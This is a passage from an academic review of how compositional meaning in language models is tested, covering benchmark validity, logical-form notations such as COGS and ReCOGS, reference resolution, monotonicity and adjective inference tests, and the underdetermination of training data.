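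Benchmark designers often skip these checks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most did define what they were measuring, but reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. (The reviewers' own agreement was moderate, so small differences in these percentages don't mean much.)

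The problem also occurs outside compositional generalisation. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that some benchmarks for the same skill ranked models in opposite orders. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that tests of the same capability usually agreed with each other, but usually weren't distinct from tests of other capabilities. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark, for example, were often as similar to those on a knowledge benchmark as to those on another reasoning benchmark.

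A general advantage of large models could produce this pattern. Kearns found that models' rankings on 19 varied tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, or 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. Kearns then tried to separate the underlying abilities with a statistical model that lets size influence each of them. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the variation that the tasks shared, whereas a single factor had accounted for 72% in a standard analysis. But a version that left out size and kept only the other change, an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, divided the variation in nearly the same way. The more even division therefore seems to come mostly from the curve, and it remains unclear how far size and ability can be separated.

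Two tests can also agree because they require answers in the same format. Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject. They also compared some of their rankings with those from an earlier project that had prompted the models differently. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.74. On four that required a freely written answer to match a label exactly, the average was only 0.25, probably because the prompts led models to format their answers differently.

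This matters for tests of compositional generalisation because all four datasets in Sun and colleagues' study require output in an artificial notation. A model that combines meanings well but handles the notation badly would do poorly on all of them, and the tests would agree because of the notation rather than because of how well the model combines meanings. To check whether this happens, we would have to test the same combinations with a different kind of answer, such as picking out the object that a phrase describes.

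## Logical forms and referents as stand-ins for meaning

A logical form is a string of symbols that represents a meaning, and many different strings can represent the same meaning. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, point out that we don't know how to specify meanings directly, so anyone who builds a test has to pick a notation, and no notation is uniquely correct. Kim and Linzen themselves wrote only that their task "approximates meaning interpretation".

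The approximation can underestimate or overestimate a model's grasp of meaning. A model that correctly identifies who liked whom can lose the mark because of how it writes the answer. A model can also earn the mark by copying. In the COGS formula for "The baby liked the hedgehog", the symbols `baby`, `like` and `hedgehog` come almost unchanged from the sentence, so a model can write them without connecting them to anything.

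### Right meanings marked wrong

Exact match sometimes fails a large share of correct answers. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) tested a network that first chooses the symbols of a formula and then puts them in order. On COGS sentences with a modified subject, such as "The cake on the table burned", its average score was 9% by exact match but 33% when the scoring ignored the order of the formula's parts. (Both figures varied a lot between training runs.)

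Funakura and colleagues measured the gap with their theorem prover, which accepts any formula logically equivalent to the reference. They fine-tuned T5-Base on the same sentences with two styles of formula. In the raw style, the phrases that introduce individuals ("there is an x such that") could appear in various places, and the variables had arbitrary names. In the normalised style, these phrases all came at the front and the variables were numbered from one.

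| Model and style of formula | Exact match | Logically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, raw | 32.2% | 63.4% |
| T5-Base, normalised | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 with five examples, normalised | 31.8% | 51.4% |

Normalising the formulas more than doubled T5's exact-match score but added only 5.5 points to the share of answers with the right meaning. Exact match alone would therefore have greatly overstated the model's improvement. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its scores are weak evidence of what it could do at full effort.

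Using a prover doesn't remove every question of notation either. Funakura and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 771 of T5's well-formed but wrong answers by their main fault. Nearly half had the wrong number of quantifiers, the symbols that introduce individuals and events, and about a third used the wrong name for a predicate. The researchers regard these as real misreadings. That is plausible when a formula leaves out a person, but one of their naming errors is `loud` in place of `loudly`, which a prover treats as unrelated predicates unless somebody adds a rule connecting them.

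### One sentence in two notations

Wu and colleagues asked how much of the failure on COGS came from its notation. By the conventions of COGS, the formula for "A hedgehog wanted to sleep" is

`hedgehog(x_1) AND want.agent(x_2, x_1) AND want.xcomp(x_2, x_4) AND sleep.agent(x_4, x_1)`

The wanting event is `x_2`, and `xcomp` links it to what the hedgehog wants, the sleeping event `x_4`. The hedgehog, `x_1`, is the agent of both. In ReCOGS, their revised version of the dataset, the same sentence becomes

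`hedgehog(31); want(8) AND agent(8, 31) AND xcomp(8, 52) AND sleep(52) AND agent(52, 31)`

ReCOGS makes the numbers random, and all that matters is that each one stands for the same individual or event throughout. It also drops the `x_` in front of each number and writes events and roles separately.

Wu and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch with and without the `x_` prefix, which seems redundant because every variable has it. In one lexical case, the training data contain the name "Paula" only as a single word, and the model must then interpret it as an object, as in "James rolled Paula". Removing the prefix raised the Transformer's score on this case from 62.4% to 81.1%, averaged over 20 runs.

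They explain this by the frequency of symbols in the training formulas, where `x` follows a comma 44,846 times and "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times. A network that has learned to write `x` after a comma will tend to do so even where the correct symbol is "Paula". Without the prefix, many different numbers and names can follow a comma, and no single symbol dominates.

Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though. When Wu and colleagues removed the brackets as well, the Transformer's score on this case was only 71.2%. Removing the prefix did not improve a recurrent network's score on this case, but removing both the prefix and the brackets raised its score on a different case, with "Paula" as the subject, from 69.0% to 88.1%. These effects would be hard to predict from the meanings, which were the same throughout.

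### Long sentences and high numbers

COGS numbers its variables by word position, so longer sentences need higher numbers. If the longest training sentence goes up to `x_47`, the model has never had to write 48, and its internal representation of that symbol is still random. More deeply nested sentences are longer, so a test of nesting also tests whether the model can use symbols it has had no chance to learn.

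Wu and colleagues dealt with this by joining training sentences together, renumbering the variables in the later formulas and connecting the formulas with `AND`. This adds no deeper nesting, but it gives the model practice with high variable numbers and long outputs. With up to 3,072 such examples, both kinds of network far surpassed the best network results the researchers knew of on the nesting cases. Wu and colleagues concluded that length had caused most of the earlier failure.

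Depth probably still matters somewhat. On SLOG, Transformers made many errors on deeply nested sentences even when they had trained on formulas at least as long as the correct one.

### Modified subjects

The numbering also affects sentences like "The cake on the table burned". Phrases like "on the table" follow the verb in the COGS training data, so their variables always have fairly high numbers, but in the test sentence they need low ones. Wu and colleagues found that their models never began these formulas correctly.

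They tried adding several kinds of sentences to the training data. Some had an object and its modifier moved to the front, which gave odd results like "The box in the tent Emma was lended". Others had "um" inserted in random places to shift the numbering. A third kind had phrases such as "painting the spaceship" added to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze".

| Training data | Transformer | Recurrent network |
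|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + objects moved to the front | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| + objects moved to the front, and "um" | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| + "painting the spaceship" phrases, with a new symbol | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| + the same phrases, with the symbol already used for "on the table" | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The last two rows differ only in a label in the formula, yet the Transformer's score differs by 58 points. Wu and colleagues take these results to show that the numbering was the main cause of the low scores. But "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" also gives the model an example of a subject with a modifier, which the original data lacked. The first two changes isolate the effect of the numbering much better, and they raised the Transformer's score to only about 20%.

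Later results also suggest that changing the notation isn't enough. In response to this criticism, Li and colleagues added 100 standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" to SLOG's training data, so that modifiers would occur with low numbers too. T5 and LLaMA still did badly on modified subjects, even with scoring that ignores variable names. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn and colleagues report that ordinary networks score near zero on the structural cases of COGS even when trained to predict a sentence's syntax instead of its logical form.

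### What stays hard in ReCOGS

ReCOGS combines the glued examples, the moved objects and the "um"s with the new notation, but leaves out the phrases like "painting the spaceship". Each original example appears with five different sets of random numbers, and the training set grows more than fivefold, to 135,547 examples.

Scoring must be more tolerant when variables are numbered at random. Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct if a one-to-one renaming of its variables turns it into the reference, regardless of the order of its parts. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not, because it uses different variables for the table and the sturdy thing.

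The networks still scored near 100% on the ordinary test, and they no longer scored zero on any of the harder cases. But on modified subjects, the recurrent network averaged only 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall. When Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering and kept the other changes, scores rose considerably. The old numbering had therefore helped the models as well as hurt them, because a model could use word order to decide which number to write. With random numbers, it has to keep track of which individual is which.

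One of the paper's reviewers worried that researchers might keep reformatting the formulas just to raise scores. Wu and colleagues accept the risk, but argue that if the new formulas have the same truth conditions as the old ones, the test is no less demanding semantically. This seems right, provided that nobody compares scores in different notations as if only the models differed.

### Formulas without variables

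Another way to avoid trouble with variables is to get rid of them. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021), because the kind of grammar they wanted to learn from the data couldn't handle variables. In their notation, "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" is

`eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))`

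This is shorter and easier to read, and models tend to score better with it. But Wu and colleagues object that it changes the meaning of some sentences. "A zebra needs to walk" becomes

`need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))`

The formula mentions a zebra twice without showing that it is the same zebra. Read literally, it means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk. Suppose that Zelda, a zebra, needs her foal to walk, and that no zebra needs itself to walk. Then the formula is true, but "A zebra needs to walk" is false. The notation has the same problem with "A zebra saw itself".

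Qiu and colleagues describe their conversion as "deterministic and reversible", meaning that a program can turn each new formula back into the original one. The program can restore the link between the two occurrences of "zebra" if it has a rule that sentences of this kind always involve one zebra. But the right program could also recover the original formula from the English sentence, and nobody would call the sentence its own semantic analysis. Kazmi and Pelletier made much the same objection to Zadrozny's lookup tables. This matters for testing because the model never has to express a link that the program restores.

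Even with this simpler notation, models still fail on the structural cases. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, pretrained Transformers of up to 374 million weights and fine-tuned them on both versions of COGS. Extra layers stopped helping after two to four layers with the variable-free formulas and after four to six with the originals, so the notation affects how deep a network the task requires. In both notations, though, almost all the gains from depth were on lexical cases, and the deepest models failed on the structural ones.

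### Extension and intension

All of these repairs still require the model to write formulas. We could instead ask it what a phrase refers to. Semanticists distinguish an expression's extension (its denotation in a given situation) from its intension (the rule or concept that determines that denotation). "Amber's friend" and "Bryan's enemy" have the same extension if both refer to Christina, but they have different intensions. If Amber and Christina fall out, "Amber's friend" may refer to somebody else, while its intension stays the same.

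The formula `friend(amber)` represents the intension, and the answer "Christina" gives the extension. The expected outputs in COGS are all formulas, so it tests only intensional interpretation. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) compares intensional and extensional interpretation of the same phrases, in both models and people.

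### The Personal Relation Task

Each question in their Personal Relation Task concerns six people connected by four relations: friend, enemy, parent and child. The prompt lists all the relations, works through one example step by step and then asks something like "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" Evelo and colleagues varied four things:

- The answer is either the person or a formula.
- The answer uses either English words or arbitrary letters, with `h` for Amber and `x` for "friend", for instance.
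- The phrase has either the form "Amber's parent's friend" or the form "the friend of the parent of Amber".
- The phrase contains two, three, four or five relations.

The letters are there to prevent copying. A model can turn "the friend of the parent of Amber" into `friend(parent(amber))` by deleting "the" and "of" and adding brackets, without using the list of relations or knowing what a friend is. To write `x(k(h))`, it first has to find out what each letter stands for.

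The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so all are now well behind the best available. GPT-4.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B are ordinary language models. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. Each of the five answered 1,280 questions. Evelo and colleagues also recruited 40 people online and kept the 32 who made no mistakes on four control questions with a single relation. These people chose names from a menu and typed formulas. The researchers did not penalise a wrong number of closing brackets.

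People scored 82.8% at naming the person and 71.1% at writing the formula, while the models scored 79.8% and 95.0%. But people answered only the shortest questions, with two relations, while the models' figures cover all four lengths. On the shortest questions alone, the models scored about 90% and 96%, better than people at both tasks, including naming the person, which was described as the models' weakness.

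The detailed results, averaged over the two forms of phrase, show where the difficulty lies:

| Answer required | Example | People, two relations | Models, two relations | Models, five relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, in English | Felicia | 84% | 97% | 87% |
| Person, as a letter | `q` | 81% | 84% | 56% |
| Formula, in English | `friend(parent(amber))` | 89% | 98% | 96% |
| Formula, in letters | `x(k(h))` | 53% | 94% | 92% |

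People had trouble with formulas only when they had to write them in letters. In English they did slightly better at formulas than at naming the person, though the difference may be due to chance, since each figure for people comes from only 64 answers. The models had the most difficulty naming a person by letter, and this difficulty grew with the length of the phrase. The form of the phrase made no consistent difference for people or models.

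Models differed widely on the hardest questions. On questions with five relations, Qwen wrote 96% of the formulas in letters correctly but named the right letter for the person only 25% of the time. A model can therefore translate a phrase into the right formula without being able to work out whom the phrase refers to. A high score on a test like COGS doesn't rule out this failure.

The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen with additional training in reasoning, and it named the right letter 78% of the time on the same questions. On questions with two relations, the two models scored about the same, 88% for Qwen and 85% for DeepSeek. Reasoning training seems to have made the difference, but this is only one pair of models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 74%, slightly more than the reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 70%.

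### Is a lack of grounding to blame?

Evelo and colleagues suggest that the models lack referential grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for. People learn to use words while dealing with real objects, so finding a referent comes naturally to them and writing formulas doesn't. Language models learn from text, which makes them good at translating one notation into another. Before running the experiment, the researchers predicted that people and models would have opposite strengths, and the difference was statistically significant, but other explanations predict the same pattern.

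People may have scored low on formulas partly because they lacked practice with the notation. The low score comes entirely from the version with letters, and few people have ever had to write `x(k(h))`. Evelo and colleagues call this kind of translation foreign to ordinary communication, and say their results don't show that people lack an understanding of intensions. The answer format may also have mattered, because a guess from a menu of six names is right one time in six, whereas a guessed formula is almost never right.

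The number of steps could explain much of the models' difficulty. To name the person, a model has to look up one relation after another, and a mistake at any step usually gives the wrong person. The models got 84% of the two-relation questions right when they answered with a letter. If each relation carries the same independent risk of error, that is about 92% per relation and about 65% (0.92⁵) over five. They scored 56% on five relations, so this calculation accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. It doesn't account for Qwen, which scored 25% when the same reasoning gives about 72%.

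Grounding explains some of the other results poorly. When the answers were English names, the models named the right person in 97% of the shortest questions, compared with 84% for people. DeepSeek's additional training also consisted of text and gave it no new contact with the world, yet it went with a much smaller drop on long phrases. Evelo and colleagues accordingly describe the weakness as fixable rather than inherent to the architecture.

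The task may also require little grounding from either people or models. Amber and Felicia are fictional, and both groups get the same written list, so finding the "referent" means finding the right entry in that list. Evelo and colleagues propose a future version that shows the characters in an image and accepts pointing to part of it as an answer. Such a test would require more grounding, especially if the human participants also got longer phrases and some practice with the letters.

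## Testing meaning through inference

Anyone who understands "The baby liked the hedgehog" knows that the baby liked an animal. We can check this with a yes-or-no question, which people and models can answer without learning a notation. The answer is "yes" because the sentence entails "The baby liked an animal", meaning that the second sentence is true in every situation where the first is true.

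### Entailment as evidence

Semanticists can't observe meanings directly, so they use speakers' judgements about what follows from a sentence as data. In clear cases, speakers agree. The textbook chapter *Meaning and Form* (2018) uses mathematical models to describe robust judgements about entailment, which it separates from weaker kinds of reasoning. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, gives two basic criteria for a theory in the logical tradition: it must get the truth conditions and the entailments right. These criteria are closely connected because the truth conditions of sentences determine which of them entail which.

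Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues go further, holding that understanding a sentence means understanding what follows from it and what it follows from. This seems too strong, because the equations 2 + 2 = 4 and e^(iπ) = −1 entail exactly the same sentences, yet many people understand only the first. Still, a model that can't identify what follows from a simple sentence has surely missed part of its meaning.

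Inference tests also avoid the need to choose a notation for meaning. Bos, in *Let's not argue about semantics*, points out that comparing a system's output with a reference answer requires choosing a formal language and deciding how to represent plurals, tense and much else. A model's answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't depend on these choices.

A yes-or-no answer about entailment contains little information, and a random guess is right half the time. A wrong answer is also hard to diagnose. If a model answers "no" when asked whether "A poodle ran" entails "A dog ran", it may have processed the sentence incorrectly, or it may lack the information that poodles are dogs.

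### Which way a sentence can change

Many tests of inference use monotonicity, a property of words like "some", "every" and "no". "Every dog ran" entails "Every poodle ran", but with "some" the inference works only in the other direction, from "Some poodle ran" to "Some dog ran".

A position in a sentence is upward monotone if we can replace the phrase there with a more general one and the result always follows. It is downward monotone if we can replace the phrase with a more specific one. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) gives the exact definition for the verb position. Treat a quantifier `Q` as a relation between the set `A` that the noun picks out and the set `B` that the verb phrase picks out. `Q` is upward monotone if

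`whenever Q(A, B) is true and B ⊆ B′, Q(A, B′) is true`

where `B ⊆ B′` means that everything in `B` is also in `B′`. For downward monotone quantifiers, `B′` is the smaller set. The noun position works the same way, and its direction can differ:

| Quantifier | Noun position | Verb position |
|---|---|---|
| some | upward | upward |
| every | downward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| not every | upward | downward |

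The last row follows from the second, because negation reverses both directions. "Every dog ran" entails "Every poodle ran", so if the second sentence is false, the first must be too. Therefore "Not every poodle ran" entails "Not every dog ran".

Reversals can also cancel out when one quantifier is inside the reach of another. Take "No puppy that chased no kitten ran":

1. Every kitten is a cat.
2. So any puppy that chased no cat also chased no kitten. The puppies that chased no cat are therefore among the puppies that chased no kitten.
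3. If none of the puppies that chased no kitten ran, then none of the puppies that chased no cat ran.
4. So "No puppy that chased no kitten ran" entails "No puppy that chased no cat ran".

The noun has become more general, even though "no" on its own only allows more specific nouns. If we change the first "no" to "some", only one reversal is left and the entailment runs from cats to kittens. An even number of reversals makes a position upward and an odd number makes it downward. A learner who knows the direction of each quantifier can work out the direction for any combination, so monotonicity suits tests with held-out combinations.

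### Holding out quantifiers and replacements

Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?*, built such a test from eight quantifiers, four upward and four downward, and seven kinds of replacement, such as adding an adjective or swapping "dogs" for "animals". This makes 56 pairings. In the hardest version, the training data contain one quantifier with every replacement and one replacement with every quantifier, which covers only 14 pairings. For example, a model might train on these two inferences:

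- "Some small dogs ran" entails "Some dogs ran".
- "No animals ran" entails "No dogs ran".

The first shows how adding "small" changes a noun, and the second shows that "no" is downward entailing. Together they are enough to work out the test item, that "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran". Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019) had insisted in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a fair test needs training data that support the generalisation in this way.

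Half of the sentence pairs were entailments, so guessing would score 50%. Two recurrent networks scored about that on the new pairings. BERT, a pretrained Transformer, scored around 75%, and rose to 100% when the training data also included every replacement with one more upward and one more downward quantifier. But all three models got much worse when both sentences began with an extra word that made no difference to the inference, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran".

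They also tested nesting. Here are BERT's scores, where depth 1 means no embedded clause, depth 2 means one, and so on:

| Training depths | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 54% |
| 3 only | 50% | 50% | 100% | – | – |

In the last row, BERT was trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses. It was perfect on new sentences of that kind but performed at chance on simple ones like "Some dogs ran". If it had worked out the complicated sentences from their parts, the simple ones should have been easy.

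Models can also learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary inference data. BERT trained only on MultiNLI, a large general collection of inference examples, scored 85% on MultiNLI's own test but 47% on the simplest monotonicity sentences. In MultiNLI, a conclusion that contains a phrase missing from the premise usually doesn't follow from it. But "No small cats ran" does follow from "No cats ran", even though "small" is missing from the premise. After adding MultiNLI to the monotonicity training data, Yanaka and colleagues found new mistakes on this kind of pair.

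### SyGNS: checking formulas by what they entail

Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) returned to logical forms in *SyGNS*, partly because it is hard to tell why a model gets an inference label wrong. Their test combines the two methods: the model writes a formula, and a theorem prover checks whether it entails the reference formula and vice versa.

The held-out combinations are pairings of quantifiers with modifiers or negation. In one version, the training data include "One tiger ran", "Two tigers ran" and "Every tiger ran", but only "one" occurs with adjectives, adverbs, "and" or "or". The test has sentences like "A small tiger ran", "Two tigers ran quickly" and "Every tiger ran or came". There were 12,000 training examples and 38,000 test examples. A Transformer trained from scratch got these results:

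| Test quantifiers | Reference entails the answer | Answer entails the reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, a | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| two, three | 91% | 21% | 12% |
| all, every | 21% | 83% | 12% |

The model handled "a" as well as "one", but mostly failed with other types of quantifier. The middle columns show that with numerals it tended to leave out the modifier, so "Two small tigers ran" became "Two tigers ran", which follows from the original but doesn't entail it. With universal quantifiers it tended to put the modifier in the wrong place, so "Every wild cat escaped and ran" became a formula meaning that every cat is wild, escaped and ran, which entails the original but doesn't follow from it.

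Accuracy often depended on the notation used for the formulas. When the training data showed modifiers only with the quantifier "two", the Transformer scored 0% on universal quantifiers in standard logical notation and 91% in a notation without variables. The formulas for "All small cats chased Bob" and "Two small cats chased Bob" differ only in the first symbol in the variable-free notation, but have different structures in the standard one. Negation added little difficulty as long as the training data included it. Embedded clauses were much harder. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, the model got fewer than 1% of sentences with two right.

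### Red cars, skilful surgeons and fake guns

Inferences like the one from "small dogs" to "dogs" depend on the adjective. Semanticists traditionally divide adjectives into classes by what they let us infer, and Partee sets out the standard scheme:

| Class | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | It is red, and it is a car. |
| Subsective | skilful surgeon | She is a surgeon. If she also plays the violin, she may not be a skilful violinist. |
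| Privative | fake gun | It is not a gun. |
| Plain nonsubsective | alleged murderer | He may or may not be a murderer. |

The denotation of "red car" is the set of things that are both red and cars. Skilful surgeons are a subset of surgeons, but we can't intersect a single set of skilful things with both surgeons and violinists to find the skilful members of each group. On this scheme, the set of fake guns has no members in common with the set of guns.

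Partee then argues against the privative class. If a fake gun is not a gun, it is odd that we can ask "Is that gun real or fake?" On her account, "fake" is subsective, and combining it with "gun" broadens "gun" to cover both real and fake guns. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, disagrees, defining a fake gun as something that is not a gun but is intended to resemble one. Ross (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, found that privative inferences are not limited to one class of adjectives. For example, a stone lion is not a living lion, though "stone" isn't privative in "stone wall".

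Subsective adjectives make a good test because they allow some inferences and block others that look similar. A small elephant is an elephant and an animal, but not a small animal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested inferences of this kind on twelve older open models, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The models scored between 33.33 and 42.67 out of 100. Five scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer every time on a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. These models' internal states did contain some of the relevant information, so the failure may lie partly in how they answered the questions.

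### Is a homemade cat still a cat?

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) examines adjective–noun pairs that people and models had probably never met. People rated 798 pairs, made from 12 adjectives and 102 nouns, by answering questions like "Is a fake crowd still a crowd?" on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Of these pairs, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

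People agreed about many of the new pairs, but not all. A fake crowd might be a group of paid actors, who are still a crowd, or a row of painted dummies, which aren't. When the researchers supplied a short story that settled which it was, people mostly gave the expected answer. Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral performed similarly to people on this version. The models did as well on new pairs as on common ones, though only six of the 28 pairs with stories were new.

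Without a story there is no single right answer, so Ross and colleagues compared the distribution of human ratings with the probabilities a model gave the five answers. Their measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Llama 3 70B did best, with an average of 0.17, and its distribution was reasonably close to the human one for 75% of pairs. Again, it did about as well on new pairs as on common ones.

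Its worst mistakes came when an adjective had an unusual effect. A homemade thing is normally still the thing its noun names, and nearly all the models answered confidently that a homemade cat is a cat. People's answers were spread evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes". Llama came closer to the human ratings when it first wrote twelve stories about a homemade cat and then answered the question for each, because it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats. Over all adjective-noun pairs, however, this method matched people's ratings less well than asking the question directly.

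A model could get many of these answers right by analogy, without combining any meanings. From the fact that a counterfeit watch is still a watch, it could infer that a counterfeit scarf is probably still a scarf, since both are accessories. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tested this explanation with a program that answers by analogy to 279 common pairs. On new pairs, Llama's ratings were closer to the human ratings, with an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.25 at best for the program. The two also tended to fail on different pairs.

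They then asked 143 people to answer by analogy. These participants could think of an analogy only 56% of the time, and some analogies misled them badly. For example, a homemade version of something usually still counts as that thing, so analogy made people much more willing to call homemade money "money". The researchers conclude that analogy explains a large share of the answers, but not all, for both people and Llama. The evidence is good for people but weaker for Llama, which learned from vastly more text than 279 pairs and could have drawn on much better analogies than the program had.

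### Negation and quantifiers in newer models

The newer tests mostly use models already trained on huge amounts of text, so they check whether a model treats equivalent questions alike, whereas earlier tests withheld combinations from training. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 basic questions and four variations of each, made with double negation, passive voice and other changes. For example, "Is it true that cats are mammals?" becomes "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" A model counts as consistent on a question only if it answers all five versions correctly.

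They ran the test in April 2026 on models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Basic questions right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

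Five versions of a question give more chances for error than one, but this explains little of GPT-5.4-mini's drop. If its errors had been independent and it had got each version right 98.9% of the time, it would have got all five right for about 95% of questions. Passive voice caused it almost no trouble, so the problem was mostly with logical changes. Gu and Chen say that negation affects models much more than people, but they didn't test any people on the questions. One version of the question about cats contains three negations, which some people would also struggle to work out in their heads.

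GPT-5.4 had the same overall consistency with and without high reasoning, but reasoning raised its consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94% and lowered it on quantifiers from 92% to 20%. With high reasoning, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong.

An earlier study, *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), found that models had a different problem with generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". This generalisation makes it reasonable to expect that a particular bird flies, but doesn't guarantee it. Models accepted the reasonable expectation 59–87% of the time, but denied the guarantee only 25–61% of the time. The correct answers were "yes" for the expectation and "no" for the guarantee, so a general tendency to say "yes" could produce much of this gap.

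### Labels depend on a theory too

Gu and Chen checked their labels by hand and describe GPT-5.4's 119 answers as overcautious, but the right label for some quantifier questions is debatable. For example, many people would say that "All unicorns are white" entails "Some unicorns are white". In standard modern logic it doesn't, because if there are no unicorns, the first sentence is true and the second is false. If any of the quantifier questions depend on this step, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them.

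The word "few" causes a similar problem for the 2020 monotonicity test, which counts it as downward in the noun position. Suppose there are a hundred dogs, five of them are small, and only those five ran. Then few dogs ran. It follows that few small dogs ran if "few" means a small number, but not if it means a small proportion, because every small dog ran. Yanaka and colleagues confirmed all their labels with a theorem prover, but a prover can only check what follows from the formulas the researchers gave it.

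Inference tests share a weakness with logical-form tests, because someone has to choose a semantics before there is a right answer. A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason in both, by copying the shape of a familiar formula in a logical-form test or by favouring one label in an inference test. But inference labels are easier to check against the judgements of ordinary speakers. Most people can say whether a homemade cat is a cat, and a researcher can record how many of them disagree, whereas few could say whether `x(k(h))` is the right formula for a phrase.

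## When the training data settle the right answer

Choosing a semantics gives every test item a right answer, but the learner has to infer that semantics from a finite set of examples, which will fit many rules. If two rules agree on all the training data but disagree on a test item, the examples alone don't determine which rule the learner should follow, a problem called underdetermination. A model that gives the "wrong" answer may have followed a rule that the data support just as well as the intended one.

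Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, show how easily this happens. They trained networks on just four examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| `aaaaaaaaa` | `a` |
| `aaaabaaaa` | `b` |
| `bbbbbbbbb` | `b` |
| `bbbbabbbb` | `a` |

The output could be the middle, fifth or rarest symbol in the input. All three rules fit the training data, but in `abaaa` the middle and fifth symbols are both `a`, while the rarest is `b`. Kharitonov and Chaabouni had earlier compared only the first two rules and concluded that Transformers prefer the middle symbol. When Wilson and Frank added strings that distinguish all three rules, 79 of 100 Transformers chose the rarest symbol every time, and none chose the middle one every time. Of 100 convolutional networks, an older design, 84 always chose the fifth symbol.

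These networks differ in their inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs such a bias to generalise at all. Restricting the learner to compositional rules wouldn't remove this need, since the rule that turned hedgehogs into cats was also compositional.

### A learner that never guesses

Geiger and colleagues proposed a condition under which the data leave nothing to guess. They imagine a simple learner that knows how each sentence divides into parts. For every step at which parts combine, it keeps a table of the inputs it has met and the result of each. If an input is missing from the table, it has no answer. The training data are fair if this learner ends up with complete tables, which requires that

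`for every combining step s, and every possible input i to s, some training example supplies i to s`

Their smallest example uses eight sentences of logic. Each has the form "if X then Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. X is `T` (true) or `F` (false). Y is also `T` or `F`, with an operator in front. The operator "not" reverses the value, and the other, called "keep" here, leaves it alone. Four of the sentences are for training:

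| Training sentence | Value of the second part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| if T then keep F | F | F |
| if T then not F | T | T |
| if F then not T | F | T |
| if F then keep T | T | T |

The learner now has a full table for the operators and another for "if", because the training data include both operators with both values and "if" with all four combinations of values for its first and second parts. So it can interpret "if T then not T", which was not in the training data. In the first table, "not T" is false, and in the second, "if" with a true first part and a false second part is false. Without the third training sentence, the learner would have no entry for "not T" and could not answer.

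The middle column matters as much as the sentences, because the last column alone is not enough to determine whether "not T" is true or false. "Not T" occurs in training only after "if F", and a sentence that starts with "if F" is true whatever follows.

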